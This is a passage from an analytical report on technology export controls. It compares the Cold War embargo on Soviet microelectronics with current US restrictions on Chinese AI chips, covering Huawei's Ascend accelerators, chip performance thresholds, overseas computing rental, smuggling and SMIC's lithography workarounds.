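Comparisons inside the bloc, such as Angstrem's success and Kristall's failure, show that management and skill mattered. They don't measure how much the embargo held everyone back, because all the organizations compared were working under it.

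Goods that Western firms could sell freely provide more useful evidence. Between 1957 and mid-1963 the Soviet bloc bought 234 chemical installations for $1.3 billion, but CIA analysts expected it to have trouble getting them running. Hanson found that such imports left the Soviet chemical industry dependent on further imports. Lind and Mastanduno repeat his story of plant managers who made a British supplier rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and the number of turns. If industries with good access to Western equipment also stayed behind, the embargo cannot have been the main cause of Soviet backwardness in general. But chips changed faster than chemical plants, so the comparison does not show how Soviet chipmakers would have done with the same access.

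Another difficulty is that the effects of planning and the embargo do not simply add up. These lags, in years, are invented:

| | Free trade | Embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Market economy | 0 | 2 |
| Planned economy | 5 | 9 |

In this example, ending the embargo would cut the planned economy's lag by four years, from nine to five. Ending central planning instead would cut it by seven, to two. These cuts add up to eleven years, more than the whole lag, so the nine years can't meaningfully be divided between the two causes by percentage. The embargo also adds four years to the planned economy's lag but two to the market economy's, so a correct figure for one would be wrong for the other.

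Weak Soviet innovation may instead have reduced the embargo's effect, since a country that cannot make good use of Western technology loses little when it is refused. Levin and colleagues draw on the political scientist Thane Gustafson, who warned in 1981 against expecting much from wider controls while Soviet policies for innovation were so ineffective. But the same weakness could have increased the effect, because a country that cannot develop its own substitutes may lose a great deal. For chips, the CIA's 1986 findings favour the second argument, because the Soviet industry did make use of the machines it got.

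Secrecy hides much of the remaining evidence. Investigators know about the smugglers they caught and the purchases listed in papers that a KGB insider, code-named Farewell, passed to the West. Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* reported from documents leaked in France that Soviet aircraft makers had saved an estimated $65 million in research costs in 1979 by using Western secrets. The Pentagon's 1985 figures probably rest on the same leak and so don't independently confirm this. They also rest on what Soviet managers told their superiors, and the Pentagon acknowledged that managers tended to inflate their savings.

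The embargo's successes are even harder to see, because a sale that nobody attempted leaves no record. In 1978 the US Commerce Department denied fewer than 5 per cent of licence applications for exports to the Soviet Union. This low rate is weak evidence of leniency, because a company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply.

### What the looser rules of the 1970s can show

Détente is the nearest thing to an experiment on the embargo's effect. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, and Levin and colleagues point out that the technology gap did not close during that time. This is fair evidence that the Soviet Union lacked more than access to Western technology. If controls had been the main obstacle, ten years of looser ones should have made an obvious difference.

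Western export controls were only somewhat looser in these years. Governments let through particular deals, such as the sale of American precision grinding machines for ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. The Kama truck plant, later known as KamAZ, imported more than $1.5 billion worth of Western equipment. But Soviet buyers still could not simply order a modern chip factory or the fastest computers. Western firms were also improving their chips quickly, so Soviet industry had to improve just as quickly to keep the gap from growing.

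Timing also makes the embargo's effect hard to measure. By the Pentagon's figures, the Western lead in microelectronics halved between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, even though export rules were tightening for the second half of that period. Soviet factories were probably putting machines from the 1970s to work while smugglers continued to bring in new ones. A change in the rules can take years to affect what factories produce, and by then the rules may have changed again.

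The relaxation of 1990 and 1991 is even less informative, because the Soviet Union dissolved before it could have much effect.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell the Soviet Union its computer-controlled milling machines. Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in violation of COCOM's rules. The French government's excuse was that those machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that COCOM did not work very well anyway.

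The Japanese machines cost $17 million, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the rest of the order. According to Galeev and Sastry, the sale got past licensing officials when Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that COCOM did not restrict, and Norway's listed Kongsberg's part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant. Smugglers usually sent such goods through other countries, but these suppliers shipped them directly. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

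American analysts discovered the new propellers in 1987, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Merton dates the exposure to 1982, which is hard to reconcile with the suppliers' visits to update the software between 1982 and 1984. A widely quoted estimate put the damage to the United States at $30 billion, but Merton explains that this figure assumed the navy would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet, so the true cost is unclear. If the French machines were nearly as good, the Japanese sale may also have made less difference than Congress believed.

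The embargo failed in the Toshiba case, but Toshiba's first refusal suggests that the controls had worked for a while. One sale was enough to end the delay because a shipyard makes propellers in small numbers and needs only a few machine tools. To modernise its chip industry, however, the Soviet Union had to get around the controls thousands of times.

### The Soviet collection programme

The Soviet Union made a serious attempt to acquire Western technology. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, it had two programmes. The Military-Industrial Commission sought single machines and documents that weapons designers could copy or learn from, and set aside about half a billion rubles a year to buy them. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought production equipment in bulk. In one year of the early 1970s, they acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals,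 99 furnaces for treating wafers and 10 aligners for positioning masks, followed the next year by 24 more crystal-growing machines and 64 more furnaces.

The CIA believed that Soviet planners had equipped Zelenograd, their centre for microelectronics, "literally from scratch" with Western technology. Angstrem, the plant that finished its 32-bit chips, was in Zelenograd, while Kristall, the one that failed, was in Kiev. Access to imported machines may therefore explain some of the difference between them, though the accounts of the Kronos do not describe Kristall's equipment.

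Much of the collecting involved no theft. The commission's programme gathered roughly 100,000 documents a year, and about 90 per cent of them were unclassified.

The commission's own records contain one of the few figures directly relevant to the embargo's effect. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year for particular machines or documents, and its collectors filled about a third of them. Pentagon analysts took this as a strong sign that export controls and industrial security were having an effect. Some requests must have failed for other reasons, such as price or a vague description. The collectors also kept looking for the missing items, so many failures were only delays. If every outstanding request had the same one-in-three chance each year, the average request would take three years to fill. The items the West guarded best were presumably the hardest to get and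 would have taken longer.

Soviet engineers estimated that papers on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years of development. But the Pentagon found that the basic time the Soviets needed to field advanced weapons had stayed about the same, because designers used what they learned to make the weapons better. Adding up the years saved on individual projects would therefore exaggerate how much the overall lag shrank.

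### Rivalry and waste

Soviet organisations often bid against each other for the machines that did arrive, which made the machines scarcer for everyone. The truck factory and the tourism operator, for example, both wanted the same IBM computer. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that ministries frequently requested identical computers through several intelligence agencies at once.

Weapons programmes were sometimes better organised. In the late 1970s three ministries jointly requested the memory for a cruise missile's computer. The embargo also caused some of the rivalry, and so some of what looks like Soviet waste, by making goods scarce. If IBM had been free to sell, the truck factory and the tourism operator could each have ordered a computer, provided they had the foreign currency.

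When the Soviet Union wasted Western goods it could buy legally, the waste is easier to blame on the Soviet system than on the embargo. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, and Merton cites a 1975 survey which found that many stood unused years later, while 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper.

The 85 per cent is weaker evidence than the idle machines, since 4,000 copiers may not have been enough for all the design offices, and some of those that traced by hand may never have had one. The authorities may also have preferred to keep copiers locked away. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* noted that officials restricted access to computers because they feared that opponents of the regime would use them, and a photocopier is even more obviously useful to a dissident. The analysts also blamed slow maintenance and disputes within and between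 ministries. Another part of the study predicted that the Soviet Union would fall further behind in computers throughout the 1980s, and that its progress would depend heavily on the Western and Japanese products it could acquire.

### The price of getting round the embargo

The Soviet government lobbied hard against the controls, which Merton suggests is perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they worked. The lobbying is reasonable evidence that Soviet leaders wanted the goods, but it doesn't show how much difference the goods would have made. Arguments about trade also divided the Western allies, which gave Moscow another reason to lobby.

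In 1980 Soviet industries estimated that some of the Western technology they had acquired saved them about 400 million rubles in research, somewhat less than the half a billion rubles the commission had for purchases that year. This suggests that Western technology was an expensive shortcut, even before counting the intelligence officers' salaries. It does not prove that the programme lost money, because the commission may not have spent the full amount and the savings exclude some acquisitions.

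The middlemen who supplied production equipment took a fee or a percentage of the price, and charged more if a deal became riskier. Some also arranged for specialists to install, test and service the machines. But Levin and colleagues note that machines often arrived without what the users needed to run and maintain them. A factory that had bought a furnace through a false company in Vienna could not easily ask the manufacturer for help when it broke down. The factory also could not be sure that the furnace was sound. After the Farewell papers revealed what Soviet collectors were looking for, American agencies sometimes arranged for them to receive sabotaged equipment and faulty designs.

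The embargo probably delayed civilian engineers more than weapons designers, even though COCOM's purpose was to hold back the Soviet military. According to the CIA's 1982 report, Western technology with both civilian and military uses almost always went to military industries first. Weapons designers also had a purchasing fund and an intelligence service to help them get it. The Kronos group, which had to write its own circuit-layout software, had low priority.

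## Huawei's AI accelerators under American chip controls

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, designs the Ascend line of AI accelerators, the main Chinese alternative to chips from the American firm Nvidia. Its first large Ascend, the 910, went on sale in 2019 and was, by its published specifications, as fast as any chip Nvidia then sold. Most of the American controls had not yet taken effect, so Huawei's record includes a baseline that the Soviet record lacks.

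### The rules since 2019

At first American officials restricted particular Chinese companies rather than kinds of chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to supply it. Since October 2022 the rules have also covered whole classes of chip sold to any Chinese buyer.

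| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei goes on the Entity List |
| 2020 | New rules stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, from making Huawei's |
| October 2022 | Ban on selling China chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 of 2020 |
| October 2023 | Wider tests catch the versions that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an accelerator and feeds it data |
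| April 2025 | Officials restrict the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for China, then allow it again that summer |
| January 2026 | Licences become possible for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Controls on data centres abroad that rent American chips to Chinese companies |

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

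### What the thresholds measure

The American rules rate chips by speed, much as COCOM rated computers, using a measure called total processing performance or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives its total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. Accelerators can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by the length in bits keeps a manufacturer from changing the rating just by quoting the speed for a different length.

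The October 2022 limit on total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800, and the A100 scored just under 5,000. But the limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections, left the processors unchanged and went on selling to China. A year later officials dropped the connection test and added one for TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under 2,400, the lowest TPP limit that could have applied to a chip of its size.

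The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory. Training a model takes a lot of arithmetic, but running a finished one (inference) often depends more on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. The H20 was therefore more useful than its TPP suggested. In April 2025 officials privately told chip companies that the government would also restrict chips with a bandwidth above 1.1 terabytes a second, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025). By December 2025 the published regulations still did not include this limit. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the restriction, put the cost to Nvidia at $5.5 billion.

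The January 2026 rule uses both measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to consider licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 scores 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900 and 6,000, so officials seem to have set the limits just high enough to let both chips through. Nvidia had also proposed the B30A, a version of its newer Blackwell chips for China. Its memory is slower than the H200's, but its TPP of about 30,000 puts it over the limit.

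### What Nvidia sells to China now

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the American government, the legal news service JD Supra reported. Under the rule that followed, Nvidia may send China no more than half as many of these chips as it sells to American users, exports must not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Officials still expect to refuse applications to export more powerful chips.

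American law permits these sales as of December 2026, but few seem likely to happen soon. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China even though it holds some licences. The Chinese government has meanwhile urged companies to buy domestic chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

Protecting Chinese chipmakers now looks like a more important motive for Beijing than the Council on Foreign Relations thought. When China turned away the weaker H20 in 2025, the Council considered this almost certainly a tactic for getting better chips. Washington then offered a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power, and Beijing held that back too, though it may be waiting for Blackwell.

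### From the Ascend 910 to the 950

TSMC made the first Ascend 910, as ITIF notes. The chip could perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about twice as many as Nvidia's V100, and drew about the same power, 310 watts against 300. These are manufacturers' ratings, and a chip's speed on real work can be much lower. The V100 was two years old when the Ascend came out, and Nvidia's A100 overtook the Ascend nine months later, so Huawei was roughly level with Nvidia.

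After TSMC had to stop making Huawei's chips in 2020, Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, whose processes are older. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that TSMC nevertheless made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of the controls. Huawei's later 910C puts two dies in one package, so that would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. The 910C is therefore good evidence of Huawei's design ability, but not of Chinese manufacturing ability.

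The Ascend 950, the successor to the 910C, has a lower TPP. The Council takes this as a sign that Huawei is struggling to make powerful chips in China. That is plausible, but the TPP exaggerates the decline. Many newer models use 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 950 has built-in support for and the 910C does not. The 950 should run those models faster, at roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second compared with 750 to 800 for the 910C.

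The table uses the companies' specifications and roadmaps. The figures for the 960 and 970 come from Huawei's September 2025 roadmap. Bandwidth is in terabytes per second. The entries for Nvidia's 2027 and 2028 chips are blank because its plans may change.

| Year | Nvidia chip | TPP | Bandwidth | Huawei chip | TPP | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | V100 (on sale since 2017) | 2,000 | 0.9 | Ascend 910 | 4,100 | 1.2 |
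| 2020 | A100 | 5,000 | 1.6 | | | |
| 2022 | H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 | | | |
| 2024 | H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | | | |
| 2025 | B300 (Blackwell) | 60,000 | 8 | Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3.2 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 200,000 | 22 | Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4 |
| 2027 | | | | Ascend 960 | 16,000 | 9.6 |
| 2028 | | | | Ascend 970 | 32,000 | 14.4 |

The 950DT is the version of the 950 with faster memory. Thompson's *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (2026) reports that Huawei has brought the 960DT forward to early 2027. According to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), Huawei plans the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029.

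### How far behind the Ascends are

The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and predicted that it would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. The prediction appears to compare Nvidia's Rubin with the 910C, which would have remained Huawei's highest-rated chip until the 960 arrived at the end of 2027. If the 960DT comes out early and meets its specification, Rubin would be between twelve and thirteen times as powerful.

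If Huawei keeps to its plans, it will stay about five years behind Nvidia or catch up slightly. The 950DT, released commercially in 2026, falls between the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022 in TPP, so it lags by four to six years. The 960 should match the H100 about five years after Nvidia began selling it. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that each Ascend generation is supposed to double the computing power of the last. At that rate, the 980 would reach a TPP of 64,000 in 2029, slightly above Nvidia's B300 of 2025, so the lag would be four years. The ratio still grows because Nvidia's ratings have been rising much faster than they used to.

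Huawei does better on memory. The 950DT is two to four years behind, and the 960 would be only one or two years behind because its planned bandwidth is higher than the B300's. This strength helps inference more than training. Huawei also needs enough fast memory for the chips, which the American controls have made difficult to get.

The controls may have caused most of Huawei's lag of about five years in TPP. AMD is a useful comparison because it also competes with Nvidia but can use TSMC and buy the best memory. Its MI325X of 2024 had a higher TPP than Nvidia's H200 of the same year. Huawei was level with Nvidia in 2019 and might well have stayed close with the same access as AMD. Attributing most of the lag to the controls probably gives an upper estimate, since Huawei could also have fallen behind for ordinary commercial reasons, as many of Nvidia's competitors have. Ratings such as TPP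 also leave out software, where AMD too has had trouble keeping up.

Ratings also overstate the 910C's performance. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that the chip performed about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, although its TPP is nearly 80 per cent as high.

### Joining chips into SuperPoDs

Huawei's answer to its weaker chips is to connect more of them. Developers already divide the training of a large model among thousands of accelerators. Each chip works on its share and then exchanges results with the others, and all of them wait for the slowest before starting the next step. A cluster's useful speed is therefore:

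useful speed = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of time spent calculating

Adding chips increases the first number but tends to reduce the last, because more chips have more data to exchange. Huawei, whose original business was telecoms networks, has tried to limit that loss with very fast connections between chips. It calls the resulting clusters SuperPoDs.

Its CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910Cs. Nvidia's comparable system at the time, the GB200 NVL72, contained 72 Blackwell chips. In quadrillions of 16-bit operations a second:

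CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 0.78 = 300

Nvidia NVL72: 72 × 2.5 = 180

On paper, Huawei's system is two-thirds faster. DeepSeek's test suggests that the 910C loses about a quarter of its rated performance in practice, relative to an Nvidia chip, which would reduce Huawei's 300 to 225. Huawei's system would still be faster if its larger network wasted less than another fifth of the time.

The most obvious drawback of the CloudMatrix is its electricity use. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it draws about 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia system 145, which is 2.3 times as much per unit of rated computing. Part of the difference comes from the network. Nvidia fits its 72 chips into one rack and connects them with short copper cables. Huawei's 384 chips and their switches take up sixteen racks, a distance too long for copper at the speeds required, so Huawei uses nearly 7,000 optical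 transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back. Each transceiver adds cost, uses power and can fail.

The newer clusters are far bigger. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed for 8,192 chips, and Huawei introduced its successor, the Atlas 960, in September 2026. The Straits Times reports that the SuperPoD design will soon connect as many as 100,000. Huawei has published little about these clusters' power use, but at the CloudMatrix's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips would need almost 150 megawatts. Nvidia's 2025 systems would need about 63 megawatts to provide the same rated computing power. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference would cost Huawei's customer some $50 million a year, but the chips themselves would cost a billion dollars even at $10,000 each.

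China can supply the electricity, but supplying the chips is harder because it takes about 230 Ascend 910Cs to match the rated speed of 72 Blackwells. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks Huawei's clusters and packaging are narrowing "the effective gap" with Nvidia. That may be true for a customer who can get a complete cluster, but using three chips in place of one makes a chip shortage worse for the country as a whole.

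### Who uses them, and with what software

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. They would equal about 81,000 H100s in total processing performance (TPP). The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use more domestic ones for inference.

Software helps to explain this division of labour. Nvidia's customers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, which developers have been building on since 2007. An Ascend is not a functional duplicate of an Nvidia chip and can't run CUDA programs, so Huawei has its own counterpart, CANN. Many AI programmers can ignore the difference because they work in PyTorch, a toolkit that runs on both. But getting the best performance from a chip usually requires routines written for that chip, and Nvidia's users have many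 more of these available.

Problems with the Ascend matter less in inference than in training. For inference, engineers can adapt a finished model to the chip once and then run it millions of times, and a crash may lose a few answers. During training, they change the model and its routines constantly, and a fault can interrupt thousands of chips for hours. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in September 2026 that the company wants Ascends to run every AI model, so presumably they cannot yet.

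Chinese companies would buy more Ascends if they could. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight supplies of components. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that some buyers of Chinese accelerators, including DeepSeek, must wait more than a year. Nvidia still had 55 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, so its withdrawal leaves a large gap.

### Renting computers abroad

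Many Chinese companies got around the controls legally. The rules forbade them to import the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent time on the same chips over the internet from data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. Kok and colleagues quote an estimate from Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supplied about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms by November 2026.

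The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that this rented capacity would equal about one million H100s by the end of 2026. Before the new rule, it expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Going by TPP, China would need about two million Ascend 950DTs to replace a million H100s. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026. At that rate, replacing the rented computers would take all of Huawei's output for more than two and a half years.

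The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s, far too few to train a leading model. Operators can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together.

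The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned operations. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", so Chinese companies have not yet lost all their rented computers. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about these older arrangements could be challenged.

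Chinese companies and their suppliers reacted at once. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that less computing power could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China", he said. Alibaba warned that it might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips suspended deliveries in South-East Asia, and bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These reactions show that companies take the rule seriously, but they came in its first days, too early to show how much it will slow them down. Young developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax are probably the most exposed, because they own few chips and may have to rent from their larger competitors.

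### Smuggling

Other chips reach China illegally. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He maintained that the company had complied with the controls.

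Huang defended Nvidia by saying that it sells to computer companies, which assemble the machines and sell them on, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A chip may therefore change hands several times before a smuggler gets it. This account of the business is accurate but also convenient for Nvidia, and senators were unconvinced. They questioned Huang about sales to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed is suspected of renting American chips to Chinese companies.

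Huang had every reason to play down smuggling, so his admission is good evidence that it happens, but he did not say how much. A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 330,000 chips, or a third of the rented capacity. But the Straits Times reports that Nvidia's most sophisticated chips reach China only "in modest quantities". Both could be true if the $10 billion covers several years and includes older models, but the commentary gives no basis for the figure, so it is weak evidence.

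Renting was probably the more important route while it was legal. The owner of a foreign data centre could buy new chips openly and in bulk, with a warranty and support from Nvidia's engineers, whereas a smuggler's customer pays extra and has to arrange repairs. If the November rule closes much of the rental market, smuggling will become more profitable.

In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott called for the door to be "slammed shut" on advanced chips going to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He counted remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand among the ways around the controls. That fairly describes its effect, but for most of the period the rules allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

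### Malaysia and other foreign buyers

Huawei is also looking for customers abroad, including in Malaysia and Egypt. The Malaysian government was leaning towards Ascends for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), according to a September Bloomberg report summarised in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). No foreign government had openly chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones before. Malaysia had not signed anything, and the number of chips was unclear.

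It was considering the older 910C, since Huawei was still making the 950 in limited numbers. In 2025 the American government had warned that using the 910C anywhere in the world could break American export rules, on the grounds that Huawei had probably relied on American technology to get the chip made. No government had yet openly defied the warning.

Two months after that report, the November rule made Nvidia's chips harder for Malaysian companies to buy as well. This could push Malaysia further towards Huawei. But Huawei would still have to deliver any Ascends a government bought, and each one it exports leaves one fewer for the Chinese developers waiting for them. In the next year or two, Huawei is more likely to make a few prestigious foreign sales than to build a large export business.

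### Whether the controls have helped Huawei

Critics of the controls worry about their longer-term effects. Brookings has published an argument that the United States should sell China highly capable chips, though not the very best, so that Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own. Otherwise Huawei might eventually build a complete set of chips and software that other countries would adopt. ITIF argues that the controls have accelerated Chinese efforts to close the gap, and that American firms need foreign sales to pay for research.

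Chris McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, draws the opposite conclusion, that Huawei's difficulties prove the controls are working. He has a stake in the policy, having worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. His comparison of chips still holds up well, but his trade forecast has been less accurate. He considered what would happen if China received three million H200s in 2026, and Beijing has held back even the 600,000 in Hong Kong.

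Both sides can be partly right, because the controls raise demand for Huawei's chips but limit its ability to make them. Without competition from Nvidia's best products, Huawei can sell everything it makes and raise its prices, and its customers have a strong reason to improve its software. But it can't fill those orders without better factories and more memory. At the moment the shortage matters more, because a company that already has a year's waiting list gains little from another order.

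Selling H200s to China would therefore do Huawei little harm in the short run, since Chinese companies would probably buy both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. In the longer run, it might take away some of the revenue and attention that Huawei needs. But Beijing has been refusing to let the H200s in, which weakens that case for selling them, because it can protect Huawei from Nvidia whatever Washington decides.

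CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues more modestly that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. It says the controls' success depends on preventing large-scale smuggling and on keeping Huawei and SMIC from producing a viable alternative to Nvidia's chips. Huawei already has an alternative for running models, though not yet a good one for training the largest, and the factories that make its chips cannot supply enough for either use.

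## Making advanced chips in China without the best tools

Huawei is short of Ascend chips because SMIC prints the processors with older machines than TSMC uses, and Chinese companies are only starting to make the fast memory that sits beside each processor. American, Dutch and Japanese export controls restrict much of the equipment for making both the processors and the memory, but they cover some steps thoroughly and others hardly at all.

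### From wafer to accelerator

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material and projects a pattern onto it through a mask, a step called lithography. Etching machines cut the pattern into the layer below, and deposition machines add metal or insulation. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times to build the transistors and their wiring, then saws the wafer into dies.

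A packaging plant then mounts the processor dies on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, and puts high-bandwidth memory beside them. Each piece of memory is a stack of thin dies. The memory maker drills tiny vertical holes through the dies and fills the holes with copper to carry signals between layers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, explains that the memory must sit very close to the processor because thousands of short wires connect the two.

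| Step | Foreign suppliers and controls | What China makes |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | American firms lead; Washington bars them from supplying Huawei | Huawei's own tools, good enough for its phone chips |
| Lithography | The Dutch company ASML leads; China cannot buy its best machines but can buy some older ones | A first generation of less advanced machines, in small numbers |
| Etching and deposition | The United States and Japan control many advanced tools, but their rules differ | Tools from Naura, AMEC and others |
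| Packaging | Few controls on the main bonding and alignment tools | A large, experienced industry, including JCET and Tongfu |
| High-bandwidth memory | American controls since December 2024 also cover memory made in South Korea | Early production at CXMT and XMC |

Differences between national rules, and delays in adopting them, leave gaps in the controls. Epoch AI notes that the controls cover the American company Lam Research's machines for etching the vertical holes in stacked chips, but not those of Japan's Tokyo Electron. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American rules six months late or not at all. Chinese factories use the delay to order years' worth of equipment.

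### Printing fine lines with coarse light

The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Only ASML sells them. ASML's records list 314 in operation, none of them in mainland China, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *ASML CEO富凯* (2026). SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In a single exposure, the best of these can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres.

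SMIC's latest process, N+3, has some features that repeat every 32 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, worked out how SMIC probably makes them by slicing up a Huawei phone chip and examining it under an electron microscope:

1. The factory prints lines that repeat every 128 nanometres.
2. It coats the sides of each line with a thin film and removes the line, leaving two walls where there was one line. The walls repeat every 64 nanometres.
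3. It coats and removes the walls in the same way, which halves the spacing again to 32 nanometres.
4. It exposes the wafer again to cut the stripes wherever the circuit needs a gap.

The last step can take several exposures. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, the patent analyst chentfred counts up to five masks for one such layer, with one for the original lines and four for the cuts. An EUV machine can often print a comparable layer in one exposure.

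Every additional exposure takes up machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Suppose that each exposure has a 1 per cent chance of ruining a chip, and that a chip has ten very fine layers:

one exposure per layer: 0.99^10 = 90% of chips survive

five exposures per layer: 0.99^50 = 61% survive

These figures are illustrative, and SMIC doesn't need five exposures for every fine layer. But they show how a process can work well on a few chips and still be expensive for mass production.

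N+3 works, and Ahmad and Wagner found that it fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process from 2020. Its finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest processors, but Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison cherry-picked because the other layers matter too. The Huawei phone chip made with N+3 uses a lot of power. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more work on one watt. Apple's advantage comes partly from better core design and partly from access to newer TSMC processes.

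Further progress will be slower. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's N5, which also dates from 2020. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend on N+4 in 2028. Although each step is an engineering achievement, that schedule would put Ascends eight years behind TSMC in density.

Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan's analysts estimated SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with three months for a similar chip at TSMC. This ties up more money in unfinished chips. Engineers also learn more slowly, because they may wait months to see the result of changing an early step.

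### How many accelerators a factory could make

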